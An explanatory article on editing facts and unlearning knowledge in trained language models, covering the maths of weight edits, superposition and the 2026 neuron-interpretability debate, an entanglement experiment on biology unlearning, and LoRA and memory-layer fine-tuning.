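# Changing Specific Knowledge or Behaviour in a Trained Neural Network Without Damaging the Rest

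## What does it mean to change one thing a network has learned and keep the rest?

Model editing and machine unlearning are techniques for changing one part of what a neural network has learned while leaving the rest unchanged. That part may be a single fact, a whole subject or a pattern in how the network responds. Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. These models are trained on so much text that their developers often discover only after training that some of it was out of date, private or dangerous.

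Correcting a fact in a database is easy because each record has an address and someone can overwrite it. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers that training adjusted together, and changing some of them to correct one fact can also alter answers on unrelated subjects.

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of numbers, the weight matrix, adds some constants, and applies a simple function to the result. Gardos (2026), in *Neural Networks I*, writes the first layer as

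h₁ = f(β₀ + Ω₀x)

where x is the input, Ω₀ the weight matrix, β₀ the constants and f the simple function (a common choice replaces every negative number with zero). The output h₁ is the layer's activation, and it becomes the input of the next layer. Each entry of h₁ is the output of one neuron. The network computes activations afresh for every input, whereas the weights stay the same from one input to the next. Editing a network, in the sense used here, means changing its weights, and the same weights take part in the calculation for every other input too.

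A language model is a network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention component, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward component of the kind in the formula above. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains how these models learn facts. The training text contains sentences such as "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf", and a model that has learned to predict the last two words has in effect learned who wrote the book.

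Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent uses the gradient to move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of text.

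Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of general text. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on questions and commands paired with good responses, and preference alignment trains it on pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better. Fine-tuning is the general term for continuing to train a pretrained model on new data, and it may adjust all of the weights or only some.

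Fine-tuning is the obvious way to correct a network, but the loss covers only the new examples. A training step that improves the answer about one book and spoils the answers about ten others still lowers the loss.

### Rewriting a fact, removing a topic, changing a habit

Suppose a model finished training before an election and still completes "The prime minister is" with the name of the prime minister who lost. Its owner wants it to give the new name, however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other countries' leaders. People usually rewrite a fact like this to correct mistakes and outdated statements without a new training run.

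When a developer removes a topic from a model, no new answer replaces the old one. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) targeted biology in a small model trained on English Wikipedia. They are concerned about misuse, since a developer may want a model that is useful to most people but no help to someone building a biological or chemical weapon. A smaller version of this task arises when a person asks a company to delete their personal data. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) cite copyright claims and the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as reasons for unlearning.

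A habit is what a model tends to do with its knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate preference alignment with a user who asks how to embezzle money. One candidate reply refuses, and the other begins with fake expense reports. Training makes the refusal more likely, but the model doesn't have to forget anything about expense reports. Developers also want to correct habits that nobody chose. For example, Jurafsky and Martin note that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with male pronouns.

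Removing knowledge from a model is easy to confuse with training the model to withhold it. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" to every question about viruses gives much the same answers as one that has lost its knowledge of virology. If the knowledge is still in the weights but doesn't appear in the output, it has been suppressed rather than removed.

### The shared objective

The three tasks have a common mathematical form. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, state it for unlearning. With θ standing for all the weights that may change, the aim is to minimise

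F(θ) + λ · R(θ)

Here F is a loss on the target, R is a loss that grows when the model gets worse at what it should keep, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much R counts.

The tasks differ in F. For a rewritten fact, F can be the ordinary prediction loss on the new answer. For a habit, it can be a loss that falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. For removal, the simplest F is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so that worse predictions on the unwanted text give a lower F. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit as the probability approaches zero, so this F can keep falling and the procedure has no natural stopping point. Fan and colleagues note that using it unmodified often makes the model collapse. Much of the research on unlearning is a search for an F that avoids these problems.

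At λ = 0, nothing protects the rest of the model. If λ is very large, the weights hardly change and the target remains. The developer has to choose a value between these extremes, and the choice is harder the more the target and the rest of the model share weights and activations. This sharing is called entanglement.

F and R must each be represented by data, with a forget set for what should go and a retain set for what must stay. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives the strict definition of the retain set, which is all the training data outside the forget set. For a large language model that is trillions of tokens, so developers use a sample, and anything the sample doesn't represent is not directly protected.

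Adjacent knowledge, which is closely related to the target but should be kept, is most at risk. For this reason, Shilov and colleagues tracked medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science separately when they removed biology. Wu and colleagues give an example within a single page, a public figure's biography, where some private details may have to be removed while the professional achievements stay.

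The forget set is also a stand-in. Someone who asks for removal usually names a piece of knowledge, not a list of documents, and Wu and colleagues observe that there may be no training text that contains only the target. Their experiments avoid some of this difficulty by using invented people. One of their datasets holds 862 facts about 100 fictitious individuals, and they pick 100 of those facts at random as the forget set, so a model may have to forget a person's birthplace but retain the same person's occupation.

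### The model trained without the data

A natural standard for removal is a model retrained from scratch, using the original training procedure, on everything except the forget set. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* credits this standard to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes the ideal as unlearning that would make the existing model indistinguishable from the retrained one.

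A model trained without biology texts would still have learned chemistry and ordinary English, and it would get some biology questions right by inference or luck. Under this standard, the edited model should match that model's performance on the forget set, including its sensible guesses. A model that produces gibberish whenever a question mentions a cell fails the standard, even though it reveals no biology.

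Retraining a model without the unwanted data is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one training run in unusual detail. The model has 32 billion weights and took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, at an estimated cost of 2.75 million dollars, assuming two dollars per processor-hour. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of those days. Anyone who removed a document from the pretraining data would have to repeat that work and the roughly nine days of later training that depend on it. A larger open model, Apertus-70B, needed about 6 million processor-hours according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), more than four times as many as Olmo 3, though on a newer chip. A company might pay for retraining once to fix a serious fault, but it cannot do so for every deletion request.

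Retraining is expensive, and it also requires someone to find all the unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flags is relevant. Using it would discard over 8 per cent of the training data. Data filtering, which leaves unwanted material out from the start, has the same problem.

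Researchers can still build the retrained model at small scale. Shilov and colleagues trained versions of their 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia without the biology articles. If a model learns facts about invented people only in fine-tuning, making a comparison model without some of those facts takes just one more short fine-tuning run. For large models, researchers mostly use a looser standard. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the goal as a model that no longer memorises the content of the forget set and preserves all other content. The retrained model is also less useful for the other two tasks, because deleting old text from the training data does not by itself add a new fact or improve a behaviour.

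### Three tests

Without a retrained model to compare against, researchers have to test the changed model directly. They need to check whether the target changed, whether the rest stayed the same, and whether the change lasts. Fan and colleagues call these unlearning effectiveness, utility retention and robustness.

Whether the target appears to have changed depends heavily on how the question is worded. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, on a single sentence per fact, then measured the probability it gave to the missing piece of each fact. The average was 0.95 on the training sentences and 0.47 on unseen paraphrases. A method could therefore remove a memorised sentence but leave the fact available in other words, or do the reverse. For this reason, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) splits both the forget set and the retain set into a training part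 and a test part, so that the final check uses questions that played no role in the change. Many earlier studies did not make this split.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists three properties that research on rewriting facts has traditionally measured: reliability on the edited prompt, generalisation to paraphrases, and locality, meaning that unrelated prompts give the same answers as before. A method can do well on two of these and badly on the third. *ALOE* (2026) reports an editing method that, after runs of up to 1,301 edits, gave the requested answer at least 95.5 per cent of the time and left at least 98 per cent of unrelated answers unchanged. On rephrased questions, it gave the requested answer only 22 to 47 per cent of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on whether users will phrase their questions the way they were phrased in the edits.

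The usual way to check that the rest of the model is intact is a broad test such as MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The average score can hide a collapse in one subject, and a collapse is most likely in knowledge close to what was changed. Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage that shows up when the model has to write its answers out. Fan and colleagues compared a method that lowers the probability of the forget text with one that scrambles the activations that text produces. Models treated with either method kept similar scores on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but the first method led to much worse results on tasks with written answers. They also show an unlearned model that picks the wrong letter on a hazardous biology question, which the benchmark counts as successful forgetting, and then writes nonsense when it has to answer freely.

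Researchers can test whether a change lasts by training the model further on unrelated tasks, storing its weights at lower precision, or searching for prompts that bring the old answers back. They may also run a relearning test, in which they briefly retrain the model and measure how much of the removed knowledge returns. These tests matter most for models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them.

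### How to read a retain–forget curve

Doing better on one of the first two tests tends to mean doing worse on the other, and a graph can show by how much. The horizontal axis shows how much of the target knowledge remains, from none at the left to all of it at the right. The vertical axis shows how much of the other knowledge remains, with all of it at the top. The unchanged model is in the top right corner, and a perfect removal would be in the top left.

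The retain–forget trade-off curve is drawn by applying a method at increasing strengths, marking the model's position each time, and joining the marks. With a good method, the curve runs left along the top edge for a long way before it drops. A straight diagonal down to the bottom left corner means that the model loses everything else as fast as it loses the target. Wu and colleagues summarize the curve by the area under it, after scaling both scores to their starting values. The diagonal gives 0.5, and a perfect method would approach 1.

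Researchers vary the strength in different ways. Wu and colleagues change the number of training steps, while *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) changes the weight on the retain term, λ in the formula above. The axes also differ between plots, so they are worth checking first. Shilov and colleagues put retain loss on the horizontal axis and forget loss on the vertical axis. The top left is still the good corner, because retain loss is low there and a high forget loss means the model predicts biology poorly.

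One model dominates another if it is at least as good at both removing the target material and keeping the rest, and better at one of them. A model that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, a term that *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (2024) applies to unlearning. A Pareto-optimal model can still do very badly on one of the two measures. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, measuring how much of the removed material still leaks out and the model's perplexity on the retain set. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so 1 is perfect. Four results on one deletion task were Pareto optimal. Two of them had perplexity below 1.3 but left more than 90 per cent leakage, so they had removed almost nothing. Another cut leakage to 38 per cent, but its perplexity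 of 79 means the model was too uncertain about the text it was supposed to keep to be usable.

The paper also sets a perplexity limit of 10 so that such badly damaged models don't count as successes, though it describes this limit as a practical guardrail, not a universal cutoff. The best result within the limit came from the paper's own method, with a perplexity of 3.27 and 47 per cent of the material still leaking.

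## Why does changing one thing disturb others?

A weight matrix multiplies every vector that reaches it, so changing the matrix to correct the output for one input also changes the output for similar inputs. For a single matrix, a short calculation gives the exact size of this side effect.

### Two keys and one matrix

Suppose a vector k reaches the weight matrix W whenever the text mentions a certain subject. Researchers who edit facts call k the key, and they call Wk, the vector that the matrix returns, the value. An editor wants the matrix to return a new value v* for this key. The smallest change that does this, counting size as the sum of the squared changes to the entries of W, is

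Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

The term v* − Wk is the correction, the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix gives now. The row vector kᵀ is the key written as a row, and ‖k‖² is the key's squared length. Since kᵀk equals ‖k‖², the edited matrix W + Δ returns exactly v* for k. Δ is the smallest change that does this, because adding anything at right angles to k to one of its rows would make the change bigger without affecting the output for k.

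For another key k', the edit shifts the output by

Δk' = (v* − Wk) × (k·k') / ‖k‖²

This is the same correction multiplied by k·k'/‖k‖². The dot product k·k' multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. It is zero when the vectors are at right angles and grows as they turn toward the same direction.

Suppose the matrix W has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and take two keys, k = (1, 0) and k' = (0.6, 0.8). W returns (2, 1) for k and (1.2, 1.4) for k'. Changing the output for k to (4, 0) requires a correction of (2, −1), and the edited matrix has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The edit also changes the output for k' to (2.4, 0.8). That shift is 60 per cent of the correction, because the dot product of k and k' is 0.6 and the squared length of k is 1. A third key, (0, 1), is at right angles to k, so its output doesn't change.

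The editor could protect k' with a slightly larger change. Replacing kᵀ/‖k‖² with the row (1, −0.75) still applies the full correction to k and applies none of it to k'. The new row is 1.25 times as long, and it pushes the output for (0, 1) by three quarters of the correction in the opposite direction. In two dimensions, no edit can change the output for one of these keys without changing the output for at least one of the others. With thousand-dimensional inputs, an edit can protect up to 999 independent keys, but a language model deals with far more than a thousand subjects.

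Ordinary fine-tuning has the same problem. For a single input k, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is a column vector multiplied by kᵀ, so each step of gradient descent also changes the output for k' in proportion to k·k'. In a full network, the disturbance from one layer changes the inputs of the next, where the function f may shrink or cancel it. The formula is exact for one matrix but only roughly predicts the damage to a whole model.

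The damage depends on how much the keys overlap, and training doesn't place keys at random. If it did, two keys of equal length in 1,024 dimensions would typically overlap by about 3 per cent (one divided by the square root of 1,024), and a single edit would do little harm to any one of the others.

### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of why unrelated things might overlap inside a network. In this account, a feature is a property of the input that the network responds to, such as the colour red or a dog's snout in a picture. The network represents each feature as a direction, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Superposition means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to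 each other.

To find out whether this really happens, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data. The network squeezes a long list of features x into a shorter activation h and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error of the recovered list, with more weight on features the researchers designate as important.

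One of these networks had five features to store in two dimensions. When most inputs contained the features, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, with some overlap between them. In slightly larger networks, the extra features first appeared as pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, then in more complicated arrangements as the features became rarer. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

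Rarity matters because overlapping features interfere little unless they are active together. If two unrelated features each occur in 1 per cent of inputs, they occur together in about one input in 10,000. When only one is active, it produces a faint false signal of the other, which ReLU with a negative constant b can filter out.

This arrangement works well while the weights stay fixed, but it offers much less protection against an edit. An edit changes the matrix, so it disturbs the output for k' every time k' occurs, even when k is nowhere in the text. For example, five features that may be unrelated in meaning could have directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If an editor used one of these directions as the key in the formula above, the outputs for its two neighbours would each move by 31 per cent of the correction, and the outputs for the remaining two would each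 move by 81 per cent of it in the opposite direction.

Superposition was also meant to explain the older observation that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. If a network has more features than neurons, it has to spread features across shared neurons, so a single neuron will respond to several features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare in large language models. They also said it was very unclear how much of their toy results would carry over to real networks.

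A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs does not prove superposition. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a model may use a modest number of concepts, some of which people don't recognise. In the commenter's example, a researcher who knows little thermodynamics might see nothing in common among the inputs that activate a direction tracking entropy.

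### The dispute of October 2026

Researchers who accepted superposition had a reason not to interpret neurons one at a time, so many trained sparse autoencoders instead. These are separate networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers gave as sparse a description of its computations as these autoencoders did.

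On 15 October, Nick Cammarata made the much stronger claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the classic evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, an American company that studies the insides of neural networks, had helped to find that evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. As IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* describes, the neuron also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

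In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Neurons in current models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two ends can play different roles.

He attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to further, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained versions of the old image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where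 a bigger network had a neuron for each kind.

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He said that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a further worry that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee they have found everything.

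The objection about definitions has some force, and Cammarata concedes part of it. He notes that the share of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A strict auditor could count these as separate things and find a lower share among the same neurons.

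The headline improvement is also smaller than it looks. Some readers compared the new 90 per cent with the roughly 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023, but the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the two figures are not comparable. A better comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. That is still a very large rise, though the tools and criteria changed between the two counts.

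Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November and studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team judged a neuron by its role in the computation instead of by whether the texts that activate it look alike. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass through the model, the language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This result gives some support to Cammarata's focus on strong activations. But Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check, and the team accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

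Evidence from outside Goodfire came two weeks later in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Shone and Dunlap (2026) produced in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

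On balance, the 2026 evidence suggests that neurons in current models are much easier to interpret than researchers believed in 2022. It supports less strongly Cammarata's broader claim that networks never pack unrelated things together.

### What each view implies for selective change

The last weight matrix in a feed-forward component takes the neurons' activations as its key. If two subjects activate entirely different neurons, their keys have a dot product of zero, and editing that matrix for one subject does not affect the other. If they activate some of the same neurons, the edit can affect both.

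If Cammarata is right, subjects mostly share neurons because they have something in common. Damage should then fall mainly on subjects related to the target, and an editor could inspect the neurons before the edit and list what else to test. If superposition is the main reason for sharing, two subjects may share neurons only because they rarely occur together. The damage could then turn up almost anywhere, and inspecting neurons would do little to predict it.

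Nanda's objections matter more for editing than for general understanding. Someone who wants to know roughly what a neuron does can ignore its minor roles, but switching the neuron off removes those roles too. For example, switching off the "do it yourself" neuron could also affect how the model handles the letters "iy". Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, and an editor working from a short description might easily miss the second role.

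Even a neuron with one clear job can contribute to unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap found one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that adds the name "John". It helps the model name both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who weakened this neuron to remove knowledge of hacking tools could also damage an answer about the Bible. The figure of 1 per cent doesn't rule out such cases, because it concerns neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts at the same moment, and this neuron contributes one concept in two different settings.

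Even when neurons are clean, there can be overlap in other parts of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running activation that passes from layer to layer. A layer often has several times as many neurons as the running activation has dimensions, so the neurons' vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, and later weight matrices receive overlapping keys. Elhage and colleagues point out more generally that superposition can occur in activations that have no meaningful neurons.

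Developers can still use readable neurons to steer a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and steered a model with them about as well as trained methods could. Steering shows that a neuron has the expected effect, but to learn how much sharing adds to collateral damage, researchers need to vary the amount of sharing and keep the rest of the experiment the same.

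### A controlled experiment on entanglement

Until 2026, the evidence that entanglement makes unlearning harder was indirect. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) kept the model fixed and varied the composition of the data. Other studies also kept the model fixed, but varied the unlearning algorithm. These results fit the idea that entanglement causes damage, but they can't isolate its effect. A forget set that is more entangled with the retain set may also contain harder or more unusual examples, and those examples could be why the model struggles to forget it.

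Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, 2026) varied the model while keeping the data and algorithms fixed. They trained six language models on the same English Wikipedia text, about 3.7 billion tokens. Each model has 254 million weights in 16 layers, with 4,096 neurons per layer and a running activation of 1,024 dimensions. The forget domain was biology articles, about 3.7 per cent of the tokens. The adjacent domain was the same neighbouring subjects that Shilov and colleagues had tracked, and the retain domain was everything else.

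The models differ in how much of their training used selective gradient masking, a method from Shilov and colleagues that steers what a model learns from biology articles into a small reserved part of the network. One model trained without it, and the others trained with it for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their steps. Shilov and colleagues designed the method so that developers could later delete the reserved part, but Wybitul and colleagues kept that part and used the method only to produce models with different degrees of entanglement.

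They then had to check that the degrees of entanglement really did differ. For each pair of domains, they sampled 1,024 blocks of text, averaged the final-layer activations over each block, and scaled the result to length 1. Each block became one point, so each pair of domains became two clouds of points. The researchers compared the clouds with three measures:

- The Variance Entanglement Score, which comes from Zhao and colleagues, compares the spread within the clouds to the separation between them. It is low when both clouds are compact and far apart.
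- Maximum mean discrepancy uses a measure of similarity that falls as two points move apart. It adds the average similarity within one cloud to the average similarity within the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity across the two. If the clouds coincide, these terms cancel and the result is close to zero.
- The sliced 2-Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. Since this is hard to estimate in many dimensions, the researchers projected both clouds onto 512 random lines, measured the squared distance along each line, and took the average.

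Less entanglement means a lower score on the first measure and higher scores on the other two. On all three measures, biology became less entangled with the rest as the share of masked training grew. The largest change was between the models with 40 and 60 per cent masked training, which divided the six models into a more entangled group of three and a less entangled group of three.

Wybitul and colleagues next applied three existing unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to predict biology text badly, focusing on the tokens it predicts most confidently, while continuing to train it on the retain set. RMU pushes the activations for biology text towards random directions and keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. Weight divergence regularisation trains the model on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting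 values. The researchers ran each method at four to six settings, with five random seeds per setting.

The six models started with different losses, so the researchers measured each one against its own starting point. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability given to the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The retain cost is the rise in loss on the retain set at that point, and the adjacent cost is the rise in loss on the adjacent subjects.

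| Method | Retain cost in the most disentangled models, compared with the most entangled | Adjacent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order among the models |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Same order as for retain cost, but the results lie close together |

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent. The model with no masked training lost the most performance on the retained data at every level of forgetting, and the six curves fell into the same two groups as the entanglement scores. The evidence is much weaker for weight divergence, because the curves lie close together and their standard errors overlap. That method's loss includes no biology text, which may be one reason that separating biology from other subjects helped it less.

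The fourfold difference for RMU needs more careful interpretation. RMU affected retain loss only about a hundredth as much as weight divergence did, so the ratio compares two very small effects. The model with 20 per cent masked training also did not fit the expected order, as it did about as well as the less entangled group.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, since their training procedure may have altered other properties of the models. The most obvious one is the location of the biology knowledge. Selective gradient masking is designed to concentrate a subject in chosen weights, so the less entangled models probably also stored biology more compactly. The experiment can't fully separate the benefit of less overlap from the benefit of a better-defined location. It also measures entanglement only in the final layer's activations, though entanglement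 can involve weights and earlier processing steps.

The same algorithms, with the same data, did less harm to models that stored biology more separately from other knowledge. This is the best evidence so far that overlap inside a network is a cause of collateral damage, though the models are small and the experiment covers only one subject.

### Shared machinery and dependent subjects

Some of the damage to neighbouring subjects occurs because they depend on the knowledge that was changed. Medicine, for example, relies on biology. A model that has lost the distinction between bacteria and viruses should do worse on a question about when antibiotics work, even if the two subjects shared no neurons. Another network trained on the same text might store the subjects with less overlap, but the dependence between them would remain in any network.

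In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, the adjacent and retain domains received the same treatment in training, so the distance between them should have stayed roughly constant. It grew, though three to four times less than the distance between biology and the retain domain. The researchers suspect that Wikipedia articles on medicine and chemistry contain biology that nobody had labelled as such. If a model loses its knowledge of cells and then predicts a paragraph about cells in a medical article badly, the loss on medicine rises even though the unlearning has worked as intended.

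Comparison with a retrained model, the usual standard for removal, can also help separate the two effects. Suppose a model's loss on medical text rises from 3.00 to 3.20 after unlearning, and a model retrained without the biology articles has a loss of 3.12. Then 0.12 of the rise comes from the absence of those articles, and the other 0.08 is collateral damage. The division is only approximate, because the retrained model still learns some biology from the medical articles. Wybitul and colleagues used a similar comparison to decide when to stop unlearning. Once a model's loss on biology rose a little above that of a model trained without biology, they treated any further rise as general damage.

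The same distinction applies to editing a fact. If a country has a new prime minister, the model's answer about the prime minister's home town should usually change too. An edit that left this answer unchanged would score well on a poorly designed test of locality, but it would make the model's answers inconsistent.

However, dependence between subjects can't explain the main result of the controlled experiment. All six models trained on the same articles, so medicine depended on biology equally in each. Yet under weighted gradient ascent, the most entangled model lost about four times as much on the adjacent subjects as the less entangled group. At least three quarters of that damage could therefore, in principle, have been avoided by training the network differently. Some of the damage in the less entangled models may be unavoidable when biology is removed.

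## Can fine-tuning be confined to a small part of the network?

A network that learns something new often loses what it learned before. Researchers have called this catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. Ordinary fine-tuning is prone to it because the training loss is computed only on the new examples.

Fine-tuning on even a small amount of new material can badly damage what a network already knows. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 quiz facts, one at a time, to a language model with 1.3 billion weights, using paraphrases of each fact. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, had fallen by 89 per cent.

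How well a model keeps its original abilities during fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that low rates tend to preserve the original model's features and abilities. It also suggests why longer pretraining makes forgetting worse. The loss of a heavily trained model rises more steeply when its weights move, so the model learns new features and loses old ones more readily.

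### Freezing layers and low-rank updates

The simplest way to confine fine-tuning is to freeze most of the layers and train the rest. When developers choose the layers to suit the task, they call it surgical fine-tuning. The update rule is

θ ← θ − η(m ⊙ g)

where g is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and m has a 1 for each weight in the chosen layers and a 0 for every other weight. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the frozen weights never move.

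Freezing most of the network limits which weights change, but the change can still affect the output for any input. If only the last few layers train, they receive the same activations as before. However, they process every input, so answers on any subject can change. Training only an early layer changes the activations that the frozen layers after it receive.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the whole weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction to it:

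W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The rank r is small. At r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the 16.8 million in W.

For an input x, the correction adds B(Ax) to the output. This term is guaranteed to be zero only if x is at right angles to all r rows of A. The single-key edit in the previous section is the case r = 1, where the key determines A and the correction to the value is B. The null-space methods used in fact editing try to avoid affecting other inputs, but ordinary LoRA training doesn't choose A to do this. LoRA trains few numbers, but the product BA usually has no zero entries, so every entry of W changes.

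LoRA reduces forgetting, but how much depends on the task. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) measured retained abilities on a scale where higher is better. After training on programming instructions, full fine-tuning scored 0.414 and LoRA with rank 64 scored 0.509. After training on mathematics instructions, LoRA with rank 256 scored 0.567, barely above the 0.559 for full fine-tuning.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, so learning less does not fully explain why LoRA forgets less. At large learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more. In the quiz experiment by Lin and colleagues, the score on NaturalQuestions fell by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning and by 71 per cent with LoRA, which is still a severe loss.

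### Writing new facts into separate slots

Lin and colleagues did much better with a memory layer, which contains a large table of slots, each with an address vector and a stored vector. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose addresses best match the current activation and outputs a weighted sum of their stored vectors. The team replaced one feed-forward component in the middle of the model with a memory layer that has a million slots and reads 128 of them for each token.

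Their method, sparse memory fine-tuning, freezes everything except the stored vectors of a few slots. It picks these slots afresh for each batch, using a score borrowed from document search:

score(i) = (share of the batch's reads that go to slot i) × log((N + 1) / (n(i) + 1))

N is the number of background batches, here 1,000 drawn from general web text, and n(i) is the number of those batches that read slot i. Suppose two slots each account for 2 per cent of the reads in a batch about a television series. If the first appears in only 9 background batches, its score is 0.02 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.09. If the second appears in all 1,000, its score is 0.02 × log(1,001/1,001), or zero. A slot that every batch reads probably serves some general purpose, such as grammar.

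In the quiz experiment, the team updated the 500 highest-scoring slots. The model learned at least as much as it did with the other methods, and its score on NaturalQuestions fell by 11 per cent. The model forgot more when the team updated every slot that a batch had read, so the memory layer alone did not produce the earlier result.

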